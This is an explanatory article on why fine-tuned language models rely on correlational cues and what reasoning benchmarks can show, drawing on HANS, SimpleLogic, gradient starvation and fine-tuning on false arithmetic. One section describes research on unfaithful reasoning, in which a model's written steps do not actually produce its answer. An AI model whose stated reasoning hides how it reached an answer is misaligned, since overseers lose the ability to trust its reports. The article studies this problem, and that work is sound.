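# Why Fine-Tuned Language Models Can Still Rely on Correlations, and What Reasoning Benchmarks Then Show

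## What correlational features are and how language models are trained and tested

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers use benchmarks to measure how well these models reason. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, often in mathematics, logic or language. A model can answer a question correctly by using the property of the question that makes the answer right, called the core feature. It can also use a correlational feature, which is another property that happened to accompany that answer in the training examples. Many papers call this a "shortcut" or "spurious feature". On most questions both features lead to the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. Researchers disagree about how much current models depend on correlational features and whether the later stages of training remove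 that dependence.

### Training a language model

A model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them automatically. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Over a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

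L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss depends only on these probabilities, so a surface pattern lowers it as much as a calculation does if both predict the next token equally well.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies next-token prediction to a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and often does not answer a question in a usable form. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finished the base models on long documents. For the larger model, this took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and all later stages took about nine days.

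Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller or more specific set of tasks. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example inputs paired with desired outputs, still using next-token prediction as the objective. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model was trained on, describes this setup in its own training recipe. The model becomes more likely to produce the desired outputs, and it can use any property of the input that helps predict them.

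Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on such comparisons, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes as a way to capture subjective qualities. They then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method, trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model.

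In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded when an automatic check accepts the answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, gives unit tests for code and an exact match with a known result as examples of such checks. In the basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the chain of thought, the text the model writes before that answer, is sound. Most recent reasoning models go through all of these stages, but developers can skip some. Ettinger and colleagues released one version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so that researchers could study the effect of reinforcement learning separately.

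### The HANS test

The best-known case of a correlational feature in language dates from 2019, when training consisted only of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The task was natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. The usual training set was MNLI, which contains about 393,000 sentence pairs that paid crowd workers helped build.

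*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) starts from a pair like the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which follows from the premise. A model that labels the pair correctly may have used the core feature, which is who did what to whom. It may instead have used a correlational feature, word overlap, by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. That rule fails if we swap the two people in the premise, because all the words still match but the hypothesis no longer follows.

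Word overlap was a good cue in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. Even the 261 were weak evidence against the cue, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second cue about negation. The pattern probably comes from how people write such data. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) suggests that crowd workers often produce an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise.

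To find out which feature models used, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of it. In the subsequence version, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced". In the constituent version, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as the clause after "if". For each of the three cues, they wrote five sentence templates where the cue gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. Half the pairs are conflict examples, in which the cue and the core feature point to different answers. They chose vocabulary that kept the generated sentences plausible, so a model could not succeed by rejecting odd ones.

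The strongest of the four models tested was BERT, a Google model pretrained to fill in hidden words (a task similar to next-token prediction) and then fine-tuned on MNLI. It scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy split as follows.

| Cue | Cue gives the right answer | Conflict examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
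| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

On the plainest conflict examples, where subject and object simply change places, BERT got none right.

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain BERT's errors on the conflict examples. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to 95 crowd workers, who averaged 76%, well below the 92% that earlier work had found for crowd workers on MNLI. But their accuracy was nearly the same on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while BERT's differed greatly between the two. Three linguists averaged 97%. BERT also seemed to have the necessary grammatical information, since other work had found it good at subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attributed the errors mainly to the training data, which did too little to make the model use that information for inference.

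They tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs built on the HANS templates to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT still handled certain of those types well. But it scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis when the added data contained only passives that didn't. It had probably learned a new cue, that a passive premise means "no entailment".

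The original result has held up for BERT, but not for language models in general. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding such cues automatically, includes a new run in which BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the word-overlap conflict examples. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested later models on samples of HANS with no worked examples in the prompt. On the conflict examples for the three cues, in the order of the table, GPT-4 scored 100%, 73.5% and 80%. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a much weaker model, showed the same pattern as BERT, scoring 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on HANS rose with model size among Llama 3.1 base models, provided the prompt contained a few worked examples.

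Which feature counts as core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds. The water behind a bird is a correlational feature when the task is to classify the bird, but it becomes the core feature, and the bird the correlational one, when the task is to classify the habitat. The survey also distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a fact about the data, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Fine-tuning data can therefore contain a spurious correlation that the model doesn't rely on. Models often do rely on such correlations, partly because training tends to favour features that are easy to extract from the input, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues showed with synthetic data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*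 (2023).

### Why a test from the same source cannot separate the two features

Developers often make a test set from a random part of the data they collected for training, so the cue agrees with the truth as often in the test as in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each correctly sort both these pictures and a test set from the same source. The network used position, so it did no better than guessing on new pictures in which position no longer indicated the shape. Such a difference between the training data and the test data is called a distribution shift.

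MNLI contains very few pairs in which word overlap suggests the wrong label. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted the training set and found complete word overlap in 2,380 of 391,722 pairs. The label was entailment in 2,139 of these, so the cue was right about 90% of the time. The other 241 pairs, where the cue was wrong, make up roughly six in every 10,000. At the same rate, the 9,815-pair set commonly used to test MNLI models would contain about six such pairs, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

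McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) provide the best evidence that such a score does not show whether a model relies on the cue, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small output layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, they ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so their MNLI scores were no help in choosing among them.

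The same ambiguity can arise in newer models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on a small set of arithmetic examples in which the first input was always two less than the answer and the second always two more. "Add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" therefore fit every example equally well. Inputs such as 17 and 5 distinguish the rules, since the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. On test items of this kind, the model did not consistently follow either rule. Its answers matched the first 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

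A short formula captures the general point. Let p be the share of test items on which the cue agrees with the truth, a the model's accuracy on those items, and c its accuracy on conflict examples. Its overall accuracy A is then

A = p·a + (1 − p)·c

A pure cue-follower is always right when the cue is right and always wrong otherwise (a = 1, c = 0). A rule-follower that ignores the cue but occasionally slips might be right 95% of the time on both kinds of item (a = c = 0.95).

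| | Score at p = 0.95 | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-follower | 95% | 50% |
| Rule-follower | 95% | 95% |

At p = 0.95 the two are indistinguishable, and so is every mixture of them that satisfies the equation. One score gives one equation with two unknowns. A second test with a different p supplies another equation, and if a and c stay the same between the tests, subtracting gives

A₁ − A₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(a − c)

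The drop in score therefore measures a − c, the model's dependence on the cue. With BERT's figures for word overlap (a = 0.95, c = 0.16), the score is about 87% at MNLI's p of 0.9 and about 56% at HANS's p of 0.5.

The condition that a and c stay the same is a real restriction. The crowd workers scored 16 points lower on HANS than on MNLI, and dependence on the cue cannot explain the drop, because their a and c on HANS were almost equal. The HANS sentences were harder for them overall. Reporting a and c separately, as McCoy and colleagues did, avoids mistaking general difficulty for reliance on a cue, but it requires knowing the cue in advance. For most reasoning benchmarks, nobody has a full list of cues.

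### Three questions and three views

The dispute over current models is about three questions. Does a model learn the core feature from its training data, a correlational one, or some of each? Does further training, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, change what the model relies on? Given those answers, what can we infer from a benchmark score about how the model will do on questions unlike the ones it trained on?

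One view is that models learn the statistics of a task instead of its rule, so they are accurate only while those statistics stay the same. The opposing view is that training on enough varied problems makes every narrow cue fail somewhere, and that large models have therefore learned reasoning procedures that work. An intermediate view is that a model combines partial procedures, each reliable over some range of problems, with correlational features that it uses where those procedures don't apply. Reasoning would then be a matter of degree.

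## The view that models learn the statistics of a task instead of its rule

On this view, BERT's errors on HANS were an ordinary result of training. Supporters cite many similar cases, including lower scores on altered benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Their best argument is about how training works, and it would apply to current models as much as to BERT. Using any cue that predicts the answer lowers the training loss, and networks tend to learn the cues that are easiest to extract, even if the rule would predict better. Once such a cue is enough to get most of the training examples right, little pressure remains to learn the rule.

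### Why networks prefer features that are easy to extract

The loss cannot separate a cue from a rule that fits the training data equally well, and *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) extends this point to correlation and causation. A model may learn how often two things occur together, or it may learn what would happen if someone changed one of them. On data that only record what occurred, next-token training produces identical gradients for the two. (A gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to the model's numbers.)

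In most real data the cue is somewhat less reliable than the rule, which ought to favour the rule. Hermann and colleagues tested whether it does. They distinguished a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built each artificial example from two numbers, the cue and the core feature, and spread both over a list of 100 values, which was the network's only input. They made the cue more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. Even an ideal classifier would sometimes give the cue some weight, so they measured how much more each network relied on the cue than an ideal classifier would.

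When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on the cue even when it was less predictive. The bias appeared, for example, when the cue was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature. It grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers, and it was much smaller in linear networks, which only add and scale their inputs. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, they proved that the bias appears with a standard nonlinear unit and is absent without it. Although the proof relies on several approximations, including a very wide network, the result suggests that language models share the bias, because they are deep and nonlinear.

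The same pattern appeared in images. A standard image network, trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, relied on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the class less reliably. On photographs of land birds and water birds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Its accuracy on conflict examples rose when Hermann and colleagues shrank the background or removed its colour, which is good evidence that availability caused this reliance.

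They did not test text, where it is harder to say in advance which features are available. Some evidence comes from the order in which language models learn. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, collects findings that a model's predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training, and that a component for predicting a word from the one before it also forms early. The paper allows for a less interesting explanation, that models learn frequent patterns first and these happen to be simple. Under either explanation, learning an easy cue first would do no lasting harm if the model later learned the rule.

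### What happens once a cue answers most examples

The argument that models often don't go on to learn the rule depends on the shape of the loss. Take a yes-or-no question, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The model computes a score m, which is positive when it favours the right answer, and converts it with q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The logistic loss is −log q, the same quantity as in next-token prediction but with only two possible tokens. Its slope is

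d(−log q)/dm = −(1 − q)

Each example therefore changes the model in proportion to 1 − q. Before training, q is 0.5, so this factor is 0.5. Once a cue has raised q to 0.95, the factor is only 0.05, so the example does a tenth as much to help the model learn the rule.

A slightly fuller calculation includes the conflict examples. As before, let p be the share of examples on which the cue agrees with the truth. A model that uses only the cue reaches its lowest loss when its confidence equals the cue's reliability, so q is p on the agreeing examples and 1 − p on the conflict examples. The average push towards a rule that is always right is then

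p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.95 this is 0.095, about a fifth of its starting value of 0.5, and it falls to zero when the cue is always right.

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). That paper analyses a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain a second. Neither feature occurs in any other class, so either is enough to identify this one. Yet the trained network does not confidently classify an example that contains only the second feature. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units that classifies points on a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. After a small shift of the points removed the overlap, it used only the horizontal coordinate.

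Which feature gets ahead depends on strength as well as reliability. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model whose input consists of a core feature of strength c and a cue of strength s. The cue dominates if

s(2p − 1) > c

The two sides of the condition are proportional to how fast the model's weights on the cue and the core feature grow at the start of training. The factor 2p − 1 appears because conflict examples push the cue's weight back down. A cue that is right 90% of the time therefore dominates if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. In simulations, the loss on conflict examples began to behave differently at the predicted threshold.

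This argument shows that a cue can delay learning of the rule, but not that the model never learns it. In the calculation above with p = 0.95, the conflict examples are only 5% of the data but contribute half of the remaining gradient. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) builds on this fact. Once the model has fully exploited the cue, the gradient from the agreeing examples shrinks, so the conflict examples make up a growing share of the total. According to the paper, that share can become large enough for a capable model to overcome its preference for the simple feature. The paper relates this to grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the training loss has levelled off.

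*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of description length. A learner should move from a simple cue to a complex rule only when the rule's better predictions save more bits than the rule itself takes to describe. A cue that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per yes-or-no answer, so a perfect rule saves about 290 bits over 1,000 examples. If the cue is right 99.9% of the time, saving that many bits takes about 25 times as many examples. More data can therefore move a learner from the cue to the rule. Marty and colleagues also identify cases in which more data hurts, because complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere then save more bits than they take to describe.

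So the view depends on cues that persist in large, varied training sets and leave few conflict examples. Word overlap in MNLI is a poor candidate, since a modest amount of extra training data largely corrected models' reliance on it. A better candidate would be a cue that follows from the task itself.

### A logic task that BERT could represent but did not learn

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, looked for such cues in a task called SimpleLogic. Each problem contains facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil"), and the model must say whether the query follows. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't matter. It has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. A short method called forward chaining solves every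 problem. It applies every rule whose conditions are already known, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until it reaches the query or nothing new appears. A problem's depth, which ranges from 0 to 6, is the number of rounds this method takes to prove the query.

Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT has enough capacity to solve SimpleLogic problems. They worked out parameter values by hand that make the first layer read the problem and each later layer carry out one round of forward chaining. With such values, a BERT with n layers can solve problems up to depth n − 2. They built the 12-layer version, and it answered every problem up to depth 10 correctly. A trained BERT that fails on SimpleLogic therefore doesn't fail for lack of capacity, although the proof doesn't show whether training can find suitable values.

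Zhang and colleagues then generated training problems by two methods. In the rule-priority method, they chose how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, wrote random facts and rules, and worked out whether the query followed. In the label-priority method, they first decided which adjectives were true of Alice and then wrote facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Picking problems uniformly would be worse, because nearly all of them would have the maximum number of adjectives and rules. They generated 80,000 problems per depth with each method and fine-tuned BERT on them. Its accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

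| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
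| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on rule-priority problems scored 95.5% on new problems from the same generator and 57.3% on label-priority problems, where guessing would give about 50%. Forward chaining works equally well on both, so the model had learned something else. Training on both kinds seemed to fix this, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-priority generator so that a query tended to have more alternative proofs.

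Their explanation is that adding a rule to a problem can make more statements provable but never fewer. For a given set of adjectives and facts, a query is therefore more likely to be provable when there are more rules. Among the rule-priority problems, about half of those with 38 rules had a provable query, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model can do much better than chance by counting rules and ignoring their content. The same tendency exists in the label-priority problems and under uniform sampling, but its strength differs, so a model that relies on it makes errors when the generator changes. This cue will occur in any set of such problems that is not deliberately built to remove it, even if the data are collected carefully.

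To check whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rule-priority data. They generated 5.6 million problems and discarded some until, for each number of rules up to 80, about half the queries were provable. The model trained on the original data scored 88.3% on balanced problems at depth 6, down from 95.5% on the original problems. Because the balanced problems came from the same generator, they attribute the drop to reliance on the number of rules. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on label-priority problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%.

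Balancing one cue recovered about 11 points but left a large gap, which Zhang and colleagues think other statistics explain. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also predict the answer, and a model can combine such features. Balancing several features at once quickly increases the number of problems that must be generated. If a share s of the problems with a given combination of features is provable, balancing them means keeping only a fraction 2(1 − s), which requires generating 1/(2(1 − s)) times as many to end with the same number. With 15 facts, s is 0.908 and the factor is about 5. Adding a narrow range of average rule length raises s to 0.975 and the factor to 20. Adding a specific number of rules raises s to 0.991 and the factor to almost 56, and some other combinations probably require even more.

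Their account of the remaining gap is an inference, since they did not show which further cues BERT used. The results only partly fit another explanation, that BERT had learned forward chaining for short proofs only. The model trained on rule-priority problems fits it, as it scored above 99% on label-priority problems up to depth 2. But on rule-priority problems, the model trained on label-priority problems did worst at depth 2, with 53.0%, and improved to 69.2% at depth 6. Cues that happened to suit deep problems better than shallow ones would give this pattern, whereas a procedure that ran out of steps would do worst on the longest proofs.

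### Training on data built to break the correlations

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, got much better results on the same task by changing the data, the training objective and the network. They also found a cue that the original study had not removed. Zhang and colleagues had balanced the unprovable problems by how far a backward search from the query would go before failing. Forward chaining stopped early on most of these problems, so a problem in which it ran for many rounds was more likely to have a provable query. Vompa and Tammet balanced the forward depth instead, so their results at a given depth are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

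They then paired each training problem with a near-copy that had the opposite answer. To make an unprovable query provable, for example, they added one rule that completed a proof and deleted another with the same conclusion, which kept the number of rules unchanged. In the rule-priority data, the pairing reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. The correlation for the number of times the query appeared in the problem fell from 0.431 to 0.078. The correlation for the strongest cue they measured, the number of rules with the query as their conclusion, fell from 0.486 to 0.131. They caution that a network might still learn to tell original problems from near-copies and apply the old statistics to the originals.

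The new training objective taught the model to answer each problem directly and, in a separate branch, to write out a proof in forward-chaining steps. Neither branch had access to the other, so the direct answer could not copy from the proof, but training on both adjusted the same network. Another change let every part of the problem statement draw on every other part, whereas most language models let a token draw only on earlier ones. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models on rule-priority problems up to depth 6, with every combination of these changes and one other that made no consistent difference. The table gives the average effect of each change on direct answers to label-priority problems, in percentage points.

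| Change | Depth 0–6 | Depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written proofs as well as answers | +18.9 | +5.3 |
| Letting all parts of the problem draw on each other | +8.4 | +2.8 |
| Near-copies with opposite answers, with proof training | +7.1 | +9.2 |
| Near-copies with opposite answers, without proof training | −0.6 | +2.2 |

The last row matters most for the dispute. Breaking the correlations did not by itself improve direct answers within the trained depth, and it made them much worse on problems from the training generator. The plain model scored 87.9% on rule-priority problems, while the same model trained with the near-copies scored 55.7%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that if a model can lower its loss only through cues, removing the cues leaves it with nothing it can learn from. This result supports the statistical view of the plain model, whose high score seems to have come almost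 entirely from correlations. It also counts against the common hope that a model will learn the rule once nothing else lowers its loss.

When training included written proofs, the near-copies did help, and a control experiment with the same total number of examples gave a similar gain. Adding layers then raised accuracy on label-priority problems of depth 6 or less, from 85.7% with 8 layers to 96.6% with 16, 99.3% with 24 and 100% with 128. The models had never trained on label-priority problems, so this was the same kind of transfer that BERT had failed at. Without the proofs, adding layers did not help. The 8-layer model scored 65.6% and the 32-layer model 61.6%.

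Vompa and Tammet also looked for signs of forward chaining inside the networks. As they added layers, they could determine more accurately from the network's internal values which intermediate statements were provable. This would be expected if the network derived those statements before reaching the answer. When every rule had a single condition, however, the answer often appeared in fewer layers than forward chaining would need, as if the network had merged several rules into one. They treat both findings as suggestive because they did not alter the internal values to test whether the answer depended on them.

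The models were less reliable on proofs longer than those in training. At depths 7 to 12, the 8-layer model scored 62.7% on label-priority problems when it answered directly. The 128-layer model scored 93.2% when it answered directly and 98.3% when it wrote out the steps first. On problems that were also larger, with up to 60 adjectives, the 128-layer model scored 78.0% directly and 83.0% with written steps. A model that had learned forward chaining without any limit would not lose accuracy like this, although a fixed number of layers limits how many rounds a network can perform before it answers.

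These were small models trained from scratch, with about 2.2 million parameters in the eight-layer version. They read symbols instead of English, and each symbol was labeled as a fact, a condition or a conclusion. The experiments show that gradient training can get past the cues in SimpleLogic, so the strongest form of the statistical view is wrong about this task, but they don't show that ordinary training would do the same. Vompa and Tammet knew the rule in advance and could generate unlimited proofs and near-copies, which nobody can do for most questions in natural language. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports no known generic solution to networks' preference for simple features and proposes one. It adds that large and diverse data appear to matter most in current practice.

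Vompa and Tammet also gave SimpleLogic problems to open language models with about 30 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them on the task. When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy on label-priority problems was close to guessing from depth 2 onwards. When they could write out their steps, Qwen 3, a model family Alibaba released in 2025, scored above 90% on both kinds of problem. For a model like this, failure to answer directly is weak evidence about whether it can follow the rules. It matters more whether the steps it writes actually produce its answer.

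### Whether models use the steps they write

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied that question with small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each example had a problem, one written step and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. (All results are remainders after division by 97, so −1 becomes 96.) A model can get the answer from the written step with one operation, or go back to the problem and do both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the first number in the written step with a random one and checked whether the answer changed.

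With error-free training data, the models used the written step. The original problem would have predicted the answer just as well, so the loss did not favour either. Wang and colleagues attribute the choice to the same preference for simple functions that leads models to rely on cues in other cases. Here, using the written step was simpler because it took one operation instead of two. When the researchers made the problem longer, so that skipping the step meant doing three operations at once, the models kept using the written step even with more errors in the training data.

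The models stopped relying on the written steps when those steps became unreliable enough. In one run, 1% of the training problems and 10% of the written steps contained a random error. The model first relied on the step and got about 90% of answers right. Later, its predictions were uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed. Finally, it computed the answer from the problem alone and got about 99% right. The written step no longer affected the answer, but the model was still applying the rule, because it carried out both operations internally instead of using a surface cue.

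Wang and colleagues then tested what happens when a cue is present. They used problems of the form (a ± b) × c, followed by a written step d × c, and took remainders after division by 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the bracket equals. They treated c values of 0, 2 and 19 as cues for the answer 0. On these problems, the models more often gave the right answer after a wrong step, and random changes to the step affected their answers less. Wang and colleagues conclude that models skip the reasoning when a cue is available.

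Their measurements don't establish this, because a model that followed every step would show the same pattern. When c is 0, d × c is 0 whatever d is, so a wrong or altered d cannot change a correctly computed answer. When c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even. When c is 2, the supposed cue hardly works, since the answer is 0 for only 2 of the 38 possible values of d. A better test would use a cue that isn't used in the calculation, such as a remark in the prompt that an expert favours a particular answer. A model that worked through the steps should then give the same answer when the remark changed.

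## The view that varied training at scale produces working reasoning

BERT learned its cues from narrow data, either one collection of sentence pairs or problems from one or two logic-problem generators. Current models train on trillions of tokens of mathematics, code, news, fiction and much else. On the opposing view, cues that work on one kind of text fail on others, so as the number of tasks grows, the easiest way to lower the loss becomes a procedure that works on all of them. The evidence for this view comes partly from experiments on whether models apply a rule learned from one kind of question to another, and partly from the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

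### How variety could favour the rule

The earlier calculation for gradient starvation illustrates the argument simply. Once a model fully uses a cue that is right on a share p of the examples, the remaining push towards the rule is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.095 at p = 0.95. If we add a second dataset of the same size in which the cue is right half the time, p falls to 0.725 and the push rises to 0.40. Adding nine such datasets instead of one lowers p to 0.545 and raises the push to 0.496, almost the 0.5 it had before training.

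This assumes that the model uses the cue everywhere or nowhere. A large model could instead recognise where a question comes from and use whichever cue suits that source. Counting bits, as Marty and colleagues did for a single task, shows what that would cost. Suppose K datasets share one rule, and each has n examples and its own cue. Describing a cue and when to use it takes b bits, and the cue leaves h bits of uncertainty per answer. The rule takes R bits, but only once. It is the shorter description if

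R < K(b + nh)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rule needs 10,000 bits and each dataset's cue needs 50, with 1,000 examples per dataset and cues that are right 95% of the time. The rule then takes fewer bits in total than the cues once there are 30 datasets. If the cues were always right, h would be zero, and more examples from the same sources would never give the rule an advantage, but it would still take fewer bits once there were more than 200 sources. Variety can therefore favour the rule even when no examples conflict with the cues, which is the case where the statistical view looked safest.

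### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on having many sources that differ from one another. Two were not enough in SimpleLogic, where BERT still relied on cues after training on data from both generators. Pretraining text has far more sources, but counting documents or websites overstates K, the number of distinct sources. A thousand sites that copy the same style of school mathematics problem share the same cues, so they count as roughly one source.

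The network must also be able to represent the rule and find it by training. Representing it is often easy, as the hand-built BERT showed, but finding it is harder because gradient training doesn't search for the shortest description. Weakening the cues in SimpleLogic did little to help Vompa and Tammet's models unless training also included written proofs. Pretraining text contains many worked solutions, which may help in the same way, but nobody balanced that text to remove cues.

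Finally, the cues must not all agree. They agree when they follow from the task itself, as the number of rules does in SimpleLogic, or when authors everywhere share a habit. School mathematics problems, for example, usually include only the numbers the solution needs, so "use every number" works in textbooks, on websites and in most tests. A shared cue needs to be described only once, so the inequality becomes R < b + Knh. If the cue is nearly always right, h is close to zero and adding sources hardly helps. The argument is therefore much better at ruling out cues peculiar to one dataset than habits common to a genre.

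### Teaching models false arithmetic

If a model uses one procedure for many tasks, changing the procedure on one task should change its answers on the others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* by fine-tuning models on false arithmetic. In one version, adding two numbers also added 3, so 4 plus 6 made 13. They changed subtraction to be consistent with the false addition. Then they gave the models word problems, such as how many cows a farmer has after starting with 4 and buying 6 more, and counted 13 as correct.

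About 3,000 examples were enough to teach the simpler false rules to models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The examples were all arithmetic expressions, not word problems. The models could hardly have recalled the false answers from pretraining, since ordinary text follows ordinary arithmetic. Chen and colleagues also made the models answer the word problems without writing any steps first, because a model that wrote "4 + 6 =" would have turned the problem into one of the expressions it had trained on.

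Chen and colleagues first changed what the digits meant, so that "2" stood for one, "3" for two, and so on. The models scored over 90% on new expressions and generally over 80% on word problems. But a model could do this by translating the digits, calculating normally and translating back, so the researchers next changed the operations. The models also applied the new operations to word problems, but less well when the rule was complicated. With a rule that turned a + b into a² + b, Llama 3.1 8B scored 20 points lower on word problems than on expressions, and Llama 3.2 3B scored 62 points lower.

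The transfer extended to images. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models that accept images, teaching them the false rules only through text, and then tested them on images of arithmetic problems. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 91.5% by the false rules, compared with 96% by the true rules before this training. LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 57.75%, compared with 72.62%. A lookup table of false expressions would not explain these results, since the models had to apply rules learned from text to images.

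In another experiment, they fine-tuned a 32-layer model while keeping some of its layers fixed. With the last layers fixed, the model learned the false expressions about as well as before, but its accuracy on word problems fell sharply. With the last 27 layers fixed, its accuracy was 80 points lower on word problems than on expressions. The same data could therefore teach the model a false rule that it applied widely or one that it applied only to expressions, and its accuracy on expressions, the training task, was nearly the same in both cases.

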